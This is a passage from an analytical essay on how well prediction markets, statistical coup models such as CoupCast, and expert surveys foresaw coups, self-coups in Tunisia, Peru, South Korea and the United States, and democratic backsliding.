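The best evidence on how a market handles this type of question comes from Switzerland. In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran three rounds of a market between January 2023 and mid-2024, covering 55 events, with about 300 traders in each round. The organisers gave each trader 10 euros to start with and let them keep what they made, so people traded for real money without risking their own. The best trader in the last round made 198 euros.

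The market's Brier score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 for most of each round. On matched questions it scored 0.046, better than the 0.073 for forecasting sites without trading (Good Judgment Open and Metaculus). Strijbis and colleagues discuss a contrary earlier result from tournaments funded by US intelligence, where markets were more accurate than a plain average of people's forecasts but less accurate than that average once the organisers had weighted and adjusted it.

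The Swiss advantage disappears when the comparison excludes elections. The paper lists 24 matched forecasts. Ten concern elections, and the paper reports the outcome of another, on the US debt ceiling, inconsistently. The remaining 13 concern events that did not happen, such as a Russian nuclear strike, a clash over Taiwan, or the fall of Vladimir Putin or Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On those 13, the market's Brier score works out at 0.017 and the forecasting sites' at 0.014, while forecasting 0% every time would have scored a perfect 0. Because none of the events happened, these forecasts can't show whether either crowd would have noticed a real danger.

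Across all 55 events, the market's prices overstated the chances by around ten points on average. Its pricing rule, invented by Robin Hanson, may be part of the reason. A trader who pushes the price of an unlikely event from 10% down to 1% earns $b\ln(0.99/0.90)$, about $0.10b$, if nothing happens, and loses $b\ln(0.10/0.01)$, about $2.3b$, if it does, where $b$ is again the sponsor's setting. Someone with 10 euros to spend on dozens of questions has better uses for the money, so the price stays too high. Strijbis and colleagues mention this risk. A ten-point error is larger than the risk of a coup in almost every country, so a price of 10% in such a market may mean a real risk of 1% or 10%.

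The researchers chose events that would hit the world economy, not with small countries in mind, and they consulted people in reinsurance and defence. The nearest thing to a coup during the project was the mutiny of Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner troops in Russia in June 2023. Trading peaked when it happened. On 31 January the market had put Putin's chance of losing office by the end of July at 12%, and Good Judgment Open had put it at 20% over a somewhat longer period.

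### What a coup model does

Statistical models avoid the problem of uneven attention, since a computer can score Guinea-Bissau as easily as Russia. The data scientist Andreas Beger and the political scientist Michael Ward published forecasts for every country for 2020 and explained their method on their site, Predictive Heuristics.

They used a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts past country-years through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether infant mortality is above some level and then whether the leader has been in office for less than three years. Each branch ends in a group of similar country-years, and the share of them that had a coup becomes the forecast for any new case that lands there. A single tree tends to fit accidents of the data, so a random forest grows hundreds of trees and averages their forecasts. Each tree is built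 from a random redraw of the country-years, with only a few randomly chosen variables available at each fork.

Beger and Ward used Powell and Thyne's coup data, which leaves out self-coups. Their predictors cover leaders and elections, the share of power held by ethnic groups, the quality of democracy, infant mortality, and the spread of mobile phones and the internet. They trained the model on data from 1960 to 2018, then used data from 2019 to estimate the risks for 2020.

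Beger and Ward also ran test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, a period whose outcomes were already known. Coup attempts occurred in 18 of about 1,500 country-years, or 1.2%. The model's AUC-ROC was 0.810, where guessing gives 0.5. With only 18 such country-years, that figure is rough. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, which is still clearly better than guessing.

Their other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), was 0.047. Recall is the share of attempts that a watchlist catches, and precision is the share of country-years on the list that had an attempt. A longer list raises recall and usually lowers precision, so AUC-PR averages precision over all levels of recall. Guessing would score 0.012, the share of all country-years with an attempt, so the model scored about four times as high. Its score means about 20 false alarms, on average, for each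 attempt caught, compared with over 80 for guessing.

The two scores look very different because AUC-ROC doesn't reflect how rare coups are. It compares pairs of country-years, one with a coup and one without. Wrongly flagging 10% of the 1,482 quiet country-years would produce about 148 false alarms, when only 18 country-years had coups.

Suppose the risk scores of quiet and coup-prone country-years follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC-ROC of 0.81. An official using those scores would face the following trade-off between missed coups and false alarms.

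| Attempts caught, out of 18 in ten years | Countries on the list each year | False alarms per attempt caught |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 12 | 32 | 26 |
| 15 | 60 | 39 |

An office that wants to catch half of all attempts must watch about 17 countries a year, roughly one of which will have an attempt. To catch five in six, it must watch 60. The table's first row is probably too favorable to the model. These bell curves would produce an AUC-PR of about 0.08, well above the actual 0.047, which suggests that the countries the model ranked highest had fewer attempts than the table assumes.

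A list of 17 would be enough reason to read embassy cables more closely, but not to cut off military aid, which might even set off a coup.

In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) used a slightly different set of models to rank 161 countries, with Burundi highest at 12%. They said Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad were more likely to have a coup than, say, Canada. None of the five had an attempt in 2017. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe that November, and Equatorial Guinea's government reported an attempt at the end of December.

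The same article includes the model's best-known result. After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, Ward and Beger produced the forecast for that year using only earlier data. Turkey ranked 11th for the risk of a failed attempt and 26th for the risk of any attempt. The year before, it had not been a high risk in their forecasts or in those of Jay Ulfelder, a political scientist who published yearly coup forecasts from 2012 to 2015. The jump is more interesting than the rank because it suggests the model picked up a change. But they ran the test already knowing about the coup attempt. A watchlist for any kind of attempt would also have needed at least 26 countries to include Turkey.

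The model's probabilities also ran high. They add up to about five attempts for 2017, which Ward and Beger thought too many because the model learned largely from decades with five to ten attempts a year. The average since 2001 had been two to four. As with the crowd's forecasts for Africa, the difficulty was judging which past period the future would resemble. The model gave the United States a probability of about 2%, partly because the country's infant mortality is high for a rich one. Using infant mortality makes sense across 161 countries, but it doesn't show whether American soldiers are likely to attempt a coup.

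### Where a coup is likely, and when

Ward and Beger say that it is generally difficult to predict when a coup will happen, and that researchers do better at predicting where. AUC-ROC doesn't measure these two skills separately. A model that gave Burkina Faso the same high risk every year and Canada the same low one could still score well. A test of timing would compare a country's predicted risk in the years before an attempt with its risk in quiet years. The published tests offer only one such case, Turkey in 2016.

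An earlier project, *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), tried to model the two skills separately. It forecast the removal of leaders in violation of their country's rules, including by coup, revolt or assassination. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force paid for the work. The monthly data covered 45 such events in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. That is fewer than two events per thousand country-months, so forecasts of the month have a much lower base rate than forecasts of the year.

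Their method assumes that countries come in two kinds, those that could have such an event and those that in practice won't. Slow facts such as wealth and type of government decide which kind a country probably is, and fast ones such as protests or conflict inside the government affect the timing. Suppose that a country has a probability $r$ of being the vulnerable kind, that a vulnerable country would have had a chance $S$ of staying quiet for as long as this one has, and that a vulnerable country at this stage has a monthly risk $h$. The risk for this month is then

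$$h \times \frac{rS}{1 - r + rS}$$

With the invented values $r = 0.5$, $S = 0.2$ and $h = 3\%$, the fraction is 0.17 and the risk for the month is 0.5%. The long quiet spell has cut the chance that the country is vulnerable from a half to a sixth. The same reasoning brought the crowd on Africa down to 28%, and it has the same weakness here, because a country can be quiet for years either because it's safe or because the officers haven't yet agreed on a coup.

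The sponsor received the forecast for April to September 2014 on 8 May. Beger and colleagues gave the highest risks to Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. The Thai army took power on 22 May, and in September Houthi fighters overran the capital of Yemen, whose president resigned the following January. One clear hit in five, plus a near hit in Yemen, is far better than one in 21. Some of the risk was already visible in the news, because Bangkok had been in open political crisis for months and Ukraine's president had fled in February. Still, the forecast listed Thailand among five countries two weeks before its coup, the best combination of place and time in the public record of these models. A model that uses monthly data on protests and conflict probably deserves more trust on timing than one that relies on yearly infant mortality figures.

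In Madagascar, even a close observer would have had little time to foresee the coup. International IDEA records that three days passed between CAPSAT joining the protesters and its colonel announcing that the army had taken power. The weeks of protest before that were a sign of trouble, but many countries have such protests without a coup, and in Madagascar the decision of one unit made the difference.

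### CoupCast

CoupCast, which estimated every national leader's risk of a coup each month, came closest to a standing early-warning service. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit foundation in Colorado, and Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank later ran it. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team trained two kinds of model, a random forest and a set of regressions, on data that included leaders' ages and military backgrounds. It first trained the regressions on data from 1950 to 1974 to forecast 1975, then added that forecast to the data and retrained them to forecast 1976, and so on. The two kinds of model performed about equally well, and much better in combination. They had only about 600 coups to learn from, which is very few for machine learning.

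CoupCast's 2019 forecasts for the world and for Africa, mentioned earlier, came true almost at once, when soldiers in Gabon seized the state radio station on 7 January, but neither forecast was specific to Gabon. The better evidence is from 2021, when, according to *Predicting Regime Change*, the system predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali. Both countries had one, though in Chad the army's opportunity came when the president died fighting rebels, which data on election dates and growth rates could not have predicted. The summary doesn't say how many other countries were rated as high that year, so the two correct predictions are weak evidence of the system's accuracy.

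One Earth Future handed CoupCast to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. According to the project's page, the original public estimates stop in August 2021, just before the coups in Guinea and Sudan, the two in Burkina Faso, and those in Niger and Gabon. Jonathan Powell, co-compiler of the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs the project from the University of Kentucky, and his team planned a relaunch for spring 2025. Newer commercial projects mostly aim at unrest in general. GroundTruth Global uses machine learning and human analysts to track volatility in developing economies, and the data company Atchai trained a language model on records of protests and political violence to identify what the protests were about.

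The foundation gave up CoupCast for reasons beyond money or staff. Its executive director told The Washington Post that he had come to doubt whether the predictions could meaningfully affect policy. A government would have to trust an estimated risk of a few per cent enough to act on it, in a country where it already had interests and opinions, and most of the countries near the top of the list were already known to be at risk. Ward and Beger likewise thought their own list for 2017 contained no surprises.

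## Whether anyone foresaw sudden moves by sitting leaders

Since the coup models described so far don't cover self-coups, a warning of one has to come from forecasting crowds, markets or people close to events. Recent cases with a good public record are Tunisia in 2021, Peru in 2022, South Korea in 2024 and the United States after its 2020 election. Because something happened in each case, they can show whether anyone warned of it beforehand, but not how many similar warnings proved false.

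### Tunisia, July 2021

On 25 July 2021, President Kais Saied dismissed Tunisia's prime minister, froze parliament for 30 days and took over all executive power. He relied on Article 80 of the constitution, which allowed a president to take exceptional measures against an imminent danger after consulting the prime minister and the speaker of parliament. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) calls this a self-coup. Others called it a constitutional coup or a military-backed one, according to MERIP (2021), a research group that covers the Middle East.

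Nine weeks earlier, the London news site Middle East Eye had reported a very similar plan. *Top secret Tunisian presidential document outlines plan for 'constitutional dictatorship'* described a leaked memo to Saied's chief of staff, dated 13 May. Under the plan, Saied would call the prime minister and the speaker to the palace, keep them there with the internet cut off, invoke Article 80 and announce on television that he now held all power. Troops would deploy at key sites, and his opponents would be put under house arrest. The memo correctly identified who would act and which article he would use, but it wrongly had the prime minister staying in office for a while.

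Readers had reasons to doubt it. A member of Saied's staff told Middle East Eye that talk of a coup was "just a Facebook rumour". The North Africa Journal's *Tunisia Islamists demand probe into 'coup plot paper'* (2021) reported that the presidency had dismissed the paper as a fake, and Middle East Eye's *Tunisia* then carried Saied's denial that he was planning a coup. Even the site's source, who was close to Saied's advisers, said that nobody had given him the plan directly. A genuine plan might also have come to nothing, since presidents presumably ignore many of their advisers' memos.

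Nobody seems to have written a forecasting question based on the leak, although "Will Saied invoke Article 80 before the end of 2021?" would have been easy to write and settle. The earliest question on the crisis appears to be Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will Kais Saied cease to be the president* (2021), which opened on 13 August, 19 days after Saied acted. Its 62 forecasters correctly finished at 0%.

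Bond investors hadn't expected the move either. On the Monday, two of Tunisia's dollar bonds fell more than 5 cents on the dollar, and two had their steepest falls on record, according to Gulf Times' *Political crisis spooks Tunisia's bonds*. Investors were already nervous, since the cost of insuring the country's debt had almost doubled over the previous year, but those who spoke to reporters talked about the long economic crisis and a delayed loan from the International Monetary Fund.

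### Peru, December 2022

On 7 December 2022, Peru's Congress was due to vote on removing President Pedro Castillo, who had survived two earlier attempts. A few hours before the vote, Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Ministers, diplomats and the head of the army resigned in protest, and Congress removed him by 101 votes to 6, according to the *Primer* (2022) from AS/COA, a policy organisation focused on the Americas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Was Peru's President Impeached?* adds that the police and armed forces called his actions unconstitutional.

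Peruvians had discussed the danger openly for weeks. In November the analyst Andrea Moncada wrote in Americas Quarterly's *Pedro Castillo Still Has a Few Cards to Play* that people suspected Castillo of wanting to dissolve Congress, but she found it "increasingly difficult to predict" how the clash would end. On 2 December Ernesto Álvarez, a former president of the Constitutional Court, told Peru Reports in *Peru's democracy in peril as President Castillo faces off with opposition* (2022) that the government was willing to dissolve Congress "even against the legal system". The article identified the country, the person and the aim, and gave the date of the impeachment vote, five days away. Álvarez was wrong about the method, because he expected Castillo to seek another confidence vote first. A Peruvian president may lawfully dissolve Congress after it has twice refused a cabinet a vote of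 confidence.

Good Judgment Open already had a question open about Castillo, though not about a self-coup. *Will Pedro Castillo cease to be the president of the Peru* (2022), which opened on 11 November, asked whether he would leave office before 2024. Only 19 people took part, compared with an average of 159 for the site's older questions. Their final forecast was 61%, or about 7% a month if the risk is spread evenly over the time remaining.

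That 61% was a reasonable forecast of impeachment, but it can't be read as a warning of a self-coup. If Castillo's self-coup had succeeded, he would have stayed in office and the answer might well have been No. A participant who foresaw a successful self-coup should therefore have lowered the forecast.

Financial markets reacted within hours, but the reaction mostly faded. Campos (2022), in *Analysis-Peru markets take in political drama as investors focus on fundamentals*, reported for Reuters that Peru's currency fell by over 2% before recovering some of the loss, while the stock index fell 3.6% and then finished the day 0.5% higher. The currency had been one of the few in emerging markets to gain against the dollar that year. Investors cared about low public debt and large reserves, which a successful self-coup would probably not have changed much by the next morning.

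### South Korea, December 2024

The best advance warning in any of these cases came from an opposition politician. On 21 August 2024, 15 weeks before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, the lawmaker Kim Min-seok said he had "well-founded reasons to believe" that the government was planning to do so. His party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, added that the government might arrest opposition lawmakers, since a majority of the National Assembly can force a president to lift martial law. Their main evidence was that Yoon had filled sensitive military posts with men from his old high school. They named the nominee for defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung. Courts have since given both men long prison sentences.

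At the time, the claim backfired on the party that made it. The leader of the ruling party asked for "even a shred of evidence", and a former prime minister from Kim's own side saw no likelihood of martial law, according to The Korea Times' *DPK's martial law claim backfires due to lack of evidence* (2024). The party had also pointed to an alleged martial-law plan from 2017, but a months-long investigation under the next government, which the party led, had found no evidence of one. Kim toned down his remarks. On 2 September the incoming defence minister told lawmakers that "talk about martial law is out of date", according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law* (2024). *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, a scholar's account, argues that almost nobody saw it coming and that people had good reason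 to treat Kim's warning as partisan banter, given how established South Korean democracy looked.

Kim repeated the warning on 25 October and accused Yoon of deliberately provoking a crisis with North Korea (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Min-seok*). On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reached a finding close to Kim's accusation, that Yoon had approved drone flights into the North to create conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). The flights took place around October 2024 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

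But Kim also raised a false alarm. Two days after the declaration, he said in an interview that he was "100 percent certain" Yoon would try again (The Korea Times, *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration*, 2024). No second declaration followed.

It's hard to say how far an outsider should have believed Kim in August. Chin and Wright's count comes to about 1.5 self-coups a year by elected leaders in the most recent decade. With roughly 100 elected governments, the risk for each was about 0.5% over the four months left in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that opposition politicians make such an allegation in 60% of cases where a leader intends a self-coup and in 5% of cases where the leader doesn't. The allegation then multiplies the odds by 12, which raises the risk to about 6%. Most South Koreans could sensibly have ignored a 6% risk, but it was high enough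 to justify lawmakers planning how to reach the chamber at night.

No forecasting site or exchange seems to have had a question on martial law in South Korea before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it in December 2024. Good Judgment Open's *Will Yoon Suk Yeol cease to be the president of South Korea* (2024) opened about four hours later. By the next morning, Polymarket had about seven contracts on the crisis, and traders put the chance that Yoon would resign before the end of the year at 73%, according to Asia Business Daily's *"President Yoon to Step Down Within a Month"*. He didn't resign, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *Will Yoon Suk Yeol be President of South Korea on December 31* (2024), which opened on 5 December. The 29 participants put the chance at 61.5%, and he was still president on that date.

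Ordinary markets reacted much faster. Yoon began speaking at about 10:30 p.m., and by 10:53 the won had fallen to a two-year low (Park, 2024, *Korean won hits 2-year low after President Yoon declares martial law*). On Korean exchanges, Bitcoin briefly lost nearly 30% of its price in won but had regained most of that by 11:30 (The Korea Herald, *Korea's crypto prices plunge, exchanges paralyzed amid martial law declaration*). These moves followed a televised announcement, so they gave no advance warning of it.

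### Questions nobody asked

Forecasts can't warn of a seizure of power if nobody asks a question about it. In Tunisia and South Korea, the alleged plans had been in the news for weeks, so question writers had time to ask about them. Nobody did, most likely because question writers follow events and don't yet count a plan that officials deny as one. A question about martial law in a rich democracy might also have looked silly or partisan.

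Contracts written in a hurry after an event can also contain mistakes. After martial law ended, Polymarket opened a contract on whether Yoon would declare it again. According to Struct's *Martial law in South Korea again in 2024*, which displays the exchange's data, 307 traders took part. The written rules gave a start date of 8 December 2025, almost a year after the end date of 31 December 2024.

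Writing forecasting questions about self-coups need not be hard. People may disagree about what counts as a "self-coup", but question writers can instead ask whether a leader has used a particular legal power, such as martial law or an emergency article. Leaders usually use such a power in a self-coup, and public records show whether they have. These questions would also count some lawful uses, but that seems acceptable for the sake of clear resolution criteria.

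### The United States, November 2020 to January 2021

In the American case, traders were betting throughout. Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in the election of 3 November 2020, and by 7 November almost every major news organisation had declared him the winner. Many bookmakers settled their bets that weekend, but the British exchange Betfair kept its market open. By 1 December its customers had matched £1.17 billion of bets, almost double the total when the other bookmakers closed theirs, according to PoliticalBetting's *Even after 38 court flops and two recounts punters are still ready* (2020).

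Traders kept betting on a Trump victory after he had lost the 2020 election. Johnson found in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* that contracts on Biden winning Georgia, Michigan, Arizona and Pennsylvania were still trading at only 90 cents well into December, after those states had certified his victory. Scott Alexander recalled in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that PredictIt, an American exchange, had Trump at 9% long after the result was clear. A comment on *2020 election prediction markets versus polling modeling* reports a price of 14.2% for a contract on the crypto exchange FTX that would pay if Trump was president on 1 February 2021. The FTX contract was the closest to a bet on a self-coup, since it would have paid out however he had stayed in office.

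These prices could have been a genuine warning. Trump was publicly fighting the result in court and pressing officials to reverse it, and he continued until his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January. A trader who gave him a one in ten chance of succeeding would have paid about 10 cents. Johnson calls this explanation the "rational chance of overturning" theory and rejects it, mainly because of one PredictIt market.

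That market was on the winner's margin in the Electoral College, the body of 538 electors that formally chooses the president. Most of the money against Biden went on a Trump win by 280 electoral votes or more, at prices of up to 9 cents in late November. To win by 280, Trump would have needed 409 electoral votes, and he had 232. If judges or legislators had handed him all five states he won in 2016 and lost in 2020, he would have won by 72. The lawyer John Eastman later drafted a plan for Vice President Mike Pence to discard the electors of seven states, which would have left Trump ahead 232 to 222, a margin of ten. Traders who seriously feared a stolen election should have bought the contracts for a narrow win, but few did.

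Johnson attributes the bets to loyalty. He compares these bettors to sports fans, who overrate their own team's chances, and thinks they picked the most extreme outcome because it expressed the most support. He finds a similar pattern at the sportsbook MyBookie, which made Trump a 53% favourite to win the election but Biden the favourite in every swing state. Bets on the national result attracted far more attention, and so more fans.

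Better-informed traders could have earned 11% within weeks, before costs, by buying Biden at 90 cents. High fees and caps on bets may help explain why they didn't correct the price. Johnson mentions both as general weaknesses of these exchanges, and the person who quoted the FTX price had reached the limit in several PredictIt markets with a few thousand dollars in total.

The timing also counts against the prices as a warning, because confidence in Biden was rising and some markets were closing three weeks before the attack on the Capitol. On the eve of the Electoral College vote of 14 December, PredictIt's contracts against Trump in the disputed states had reached up to 97 cents, well above Johnson's figure for December, according to Florida Politics' *Prediction market finally gives up on Donald Trump*. After the vote, some sportsbooks finally paid people who had bet on Biden, according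 to *2020 Election Odds & Predictions*.

The contracts were about whether Trump would succeed, not whether he would try, so their price should have fallen when the vote made success much harder. By December, newspapers were already reporting the attempt. The authorities needed to know whether a crowd might try to stop Congress from counting the votes on 6 January, and a contract on who had won the election couldn't help with that. Overall, the evidence favours mispricing, with perhaps a cent or two of real concern in the price. People who took the 10% seriously were right to worry about Trump's intentions, but the price was weak evidence for that worry.

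Scholars still disagree about whether the event was an attempted coup, so a contract on "an attempted coup in the United States" would have been hard to settle. The Cline Center classes it as an attempted self-coup, as do Chin and Wright. Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank, who were then running CoupCast, argued in The Conversation that week that it was the election violence of a fragile democracy, not a coup. Trump denies any wrongdoing, and in February 2021 the Senate acquitted him of inciting an insurrection, with 57 of 100 senators voting to convict, ten short of the two-thirds required.

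### Why a leader's own move is harder to foresee

A colonel who wants to depose a president has to recruit other officers, any of whom may talk, while a president already commands the army. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before he went on television, and several have testified that he told them his decision instead of asking for their views, according to Kim Tong-hyung (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. He called nine others too late or not at all.

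The decision can also come very late, though in Yoon's case judges and prosecutors disagree about when it came. The court that sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 found that he had planned martial law only two days ahead. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026) reports that the special prosecutor has appealed, arguing that preparations began before October 2023 and citing a notebook with step-by-step plans. A second special counsel sees signs that a military unit was preparing in the first half of 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024* (2026). According to an account in The Korea Times (2025), Yoon talked of "emergency measures" at a dinner in early August, and his defence minister started formal preparations after a meeting on 24 November.

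The High Court's finding about the drones is hard to reconcile with a two-day plan, although a leader can prepare for something long before deciding to do it. If the trial court is right, nobody in August could have foreseen the date, because Yoon hadn't chosen one. If the prosecutor is right, for more than a year there was a plan that someone could have discovered.

Preparation probably helps a self-coup succeed, and it leaves signs. Castillo's army chief resigned instead of helping him, and Yoon's martial law lasted only hours. Most self-coups on Chin and Wright's list succeeded, which suggests that most leaders prepare better than these two did. Hasty attempts may therefore be both the hardest to foresee and the most likely to fail, though this is a guess from very few cases.

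Even when there are traces, they are often ambiguous. Many presidents quarrel with the legislature, promote old friends or complain that the law ties their hands, but very few send soldiers into parliament. Incomplete records make it harder to know how few. In September 2024, a participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative question on African coups noticed that Powell and Thyne's list omitted Saied's move, even though the question's rules counted self-coups. The participant worried that the base rates were too low, but then checked Wikipedia's page on self-coups and decided that such cases were too rare to matter.

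Forecasters do have one advantage with self-coups, because they know who would carry one out. Sometimes they also know when the leader might act, because opponents or the law have set a date. Castillo acted on the day Congress was due to vote on removing him, and American law required Congress to count the electoral votes on 6 January. Anyone could tell in advance that those days were dangerous. Saied and Yoon faced no comparable deadline that outsiders could see.

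## Do expert surveys measure backsliding or the experts' pessimism?

Yoon's and Castillo's attempts to seize power each unfolded within hours, but backsliding is slow and mostly public, so specialists ought to forecast it better than they forecast coups. Bright Line Watch has now collected enough probability estimates from American political scientists for someone to check their accuracy.

### Forecasts of 45%, events at 22%

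The project recruits its panel from the political science faculties of US universities. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) report in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* that the mailing list has about 10,000 addresses and that 500 to 1,000 people usually reply. Little coded 73 of the 82 events in four past surveys as plainly bad for democracy, such as disputes over an election result leading to more than ten deaths from violence nationwide. By the time of the study, 69 of the 73 had a clear outcome, and an average of 254 experts had given a probability for each.

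The average forecast was about 45%, and 22% of the events happened. The gap was particularly wide in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

Individual experts were well calibrated only for events they thought very unlikely. Their forecasts below 10% averaged 5%, and those events happened 3% of the time. Events they put at 40% to 50% happened less than a quarter of the time, and those they put above 90% happened 61% of the time.

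The panel's medians separated the events that happened from those that didn't much better than those figures suggest. Forty events had a median below 50%, and only one of them happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Sixteen had a median above 75%, and 13 of them happened. Since 22% of all the events happened, or about 15, few of the 13 with medians in between can have happened. Events the panel rated more likely than not therefore usually happened only if the median was above 75%.

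Two of the three misses above 75% concerned the 2024 election. The experts expected Trump to attack the late shift towards the Democrats as officials counted mail votes, and to encourage violence or intimidation during the voting or the count. Trump won, so he had little reason to attack the count. The experts may have been right about what he would do after a narrow loss, in which case a single surprise, his win, could have caused several misses. Little concedes that the outcomes are almost certainly correlated, which makes it hard to put a margin of error on the gap. But Little thinks the gap is too large and too consistent across the surveys to be chance.

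Part of the gap may come from experts' lack of knowledge rather than their pessimism. People who know little about a question tend to answer near 50%, so if only one event in five happens, a panel that leans towards 50% will overestimate the chances even if nobody on it is pessimistic. The Swiss market described earlier overstated the chances of geopolitical events by about ten points, although its traders were not judging good or bad news for democracy. To separate pessimism from lack of knowledge, Little would have needed many neutral or welcome events, but the surveys included only nine neutral ones, such as Biden's nomination in 2024.

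### Which experts overshot most

Differences between experts suggest that pessimism also matters. Little sorted the panel by subfield and found that scholars of American politics overshot the least, though still by almost 20 percentage points. Their mean squared error (Brier score) was just below 0.20. Scholars of international relations, political theory and comparative politics were somewhat more pessimistic and less accurate. People in other subfields or outside political science did worst, only slightly better than answering 50% every time.

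Little also split the panel into quarters by each expert's rating of American democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The quarter with the lowest ratings overshot the most, and its forecasts were barely more accurate than answering 50% to every question. The other three quarters were more accurate. Experts who had completed only one or two surveys also did worse than those who had completed ten or more, although accuracy did not improve steadily in between.

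Experts can be pessimistic without being inaccurate. Little mentions a tournament on threats to human survival in which specialists were much more pessimistic than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later compared the two groups on the tournament's short-run questions and found them about equally accurate.

Party loyalty could explain some of the experts' pessimism. Bright Line Watch doesn't ask its experts which party they support, because it wants to show that it values them for their expertise. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, most of whom belong to the project, accept that the panel probably leans Democratic, as American university faculties do. They compared the experts with ordinary Americans on 30 principles of democracy, such as whether courts can limit the president. The share of experts who thought the country met each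 principle correlated at about 0.80 with the share of Democrats who thought so, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation with Republicans was moderate until late 2019, collapsed after the 2020 election, and partly recovered in late 2022. The researchers add that Democrats may have judged these principles more accurately than Republicans, which they can't determine from their data.

Some outsiders are less polite about it. A commenter under *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, a forum post that announced the project's joint venture with Metaculus, called the organisers left-wing academics and accused them of leaving out every question that might flatter the Trump administration. The complaint about the choice of questions has some force. If a survey asks almost only about misdeeds by one side, a partisan panel will look pessimistic, and nobody can see whether it would be too cheerful about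 the other side. The one event with a median below 50% that came true was the indictment of a Democratic president's son. A single case proves little, but a Democratic panel would be likely to err in that direction. (It is also debatable whether such an indictment is bad for democracy at all.)

The most pessimistic experts give the lowest ratings, but the difference is not large. Across the surveys, the panel rated American democracy 65 on average, while experts whose average forecast error was under ten points rated it 70.

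### From 0.20 to 0.10

Taken one at a time, the experts' forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.20. Little reduced it in two ways. One was to replace the few hundred answers to each question with their median. The reason that this helps is easiest to see with the mean. Suppose that $n$ experts give forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for one event, that their mean is $\bar f$, and that the outcome $o$ is 1 or 0. Then

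$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o)^2 = (\bar f - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individual experts, and the right side is the squared error of their mean forecast plus a term for how much they disagree. If two experts say 40% and 80% and the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.64, an average of 0.40. Their mean forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.36, and the 0.04 difference is the disagreement term. Taking the median has roughly the same effect, and it lowered the error on the 69 events from 0.20 to 0.17. The experts' shared bias remained because it is part of $\bar f$.

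The other way was the curve mentioned earlier, which deals with that bias. For a new median $m$, the adjusted forecast is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(m)}}$$

where $s$ is a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces (a spline) and the outer formula keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit bends $s$ to match how often events with similar medians happened. A median near 100% comes out almost unchanged, while 50% becomes 14%. Little also fitted a curve of this kind to the individual forecasts.

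The table gives the results with three simple strategies for comparison. The errors for those strategies follow from the 22% of events that happened.

| Forecast for the 69 events | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 0% for every event | 0.22 |
| Individual experts, as given | 0.20 |
| Median of the experts, as given | 0.17 |
| 22% for every event | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
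| Median of the experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

The raw median was no more accurate than answering 22% every time. This is a harsh comparison because nobody could have known the 22% in advance, but it shows how much the bias reduced accuracy. The adjusted median did far better because the experts were already good at ranking the events by likelihood (discrimination), and the curve corrected their poor calibration.

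The 0.10 probably overstates the method's accuracy. Little fitted the curve and tested it on the same 69 outcomes, and a flexible curve can fit chance patterns in so few points. A stricter test would fit the curve to three of the surveys and then forecast the events in the fourth. Little reports no such test, so the forecasts made after the study are the fairest check.

### The forecasts for Trump's second term

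Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) reports the answers of 539 political scientists surveyed in the second half of November 2024. The ranges in the table's last column are inferred from the neighbouring figures, assuming that a higher median always gets a higher adjusted forecast.

| Event | Median forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The administration has the Justice Department suspend a prosecution over the 2020 election or 6 January | 98% | About the same |
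| Trump pardons himself | 79% | Above 50% |
| The administration has the department investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | Above 50% |
| Trump creates a board that can recommend the removal of generals | 70% | 41% |
| The administration detains and deports millions of immigrants | 67% | 14% to 41% |
| Trump's appointees challenge a broadcaster's licence | 65% | 14% to 41% |
| The administration fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | 14% to 41% |
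| The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, loses the post by June 2025 | 50% | 14% |
| Trump tries to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | 14% or less |

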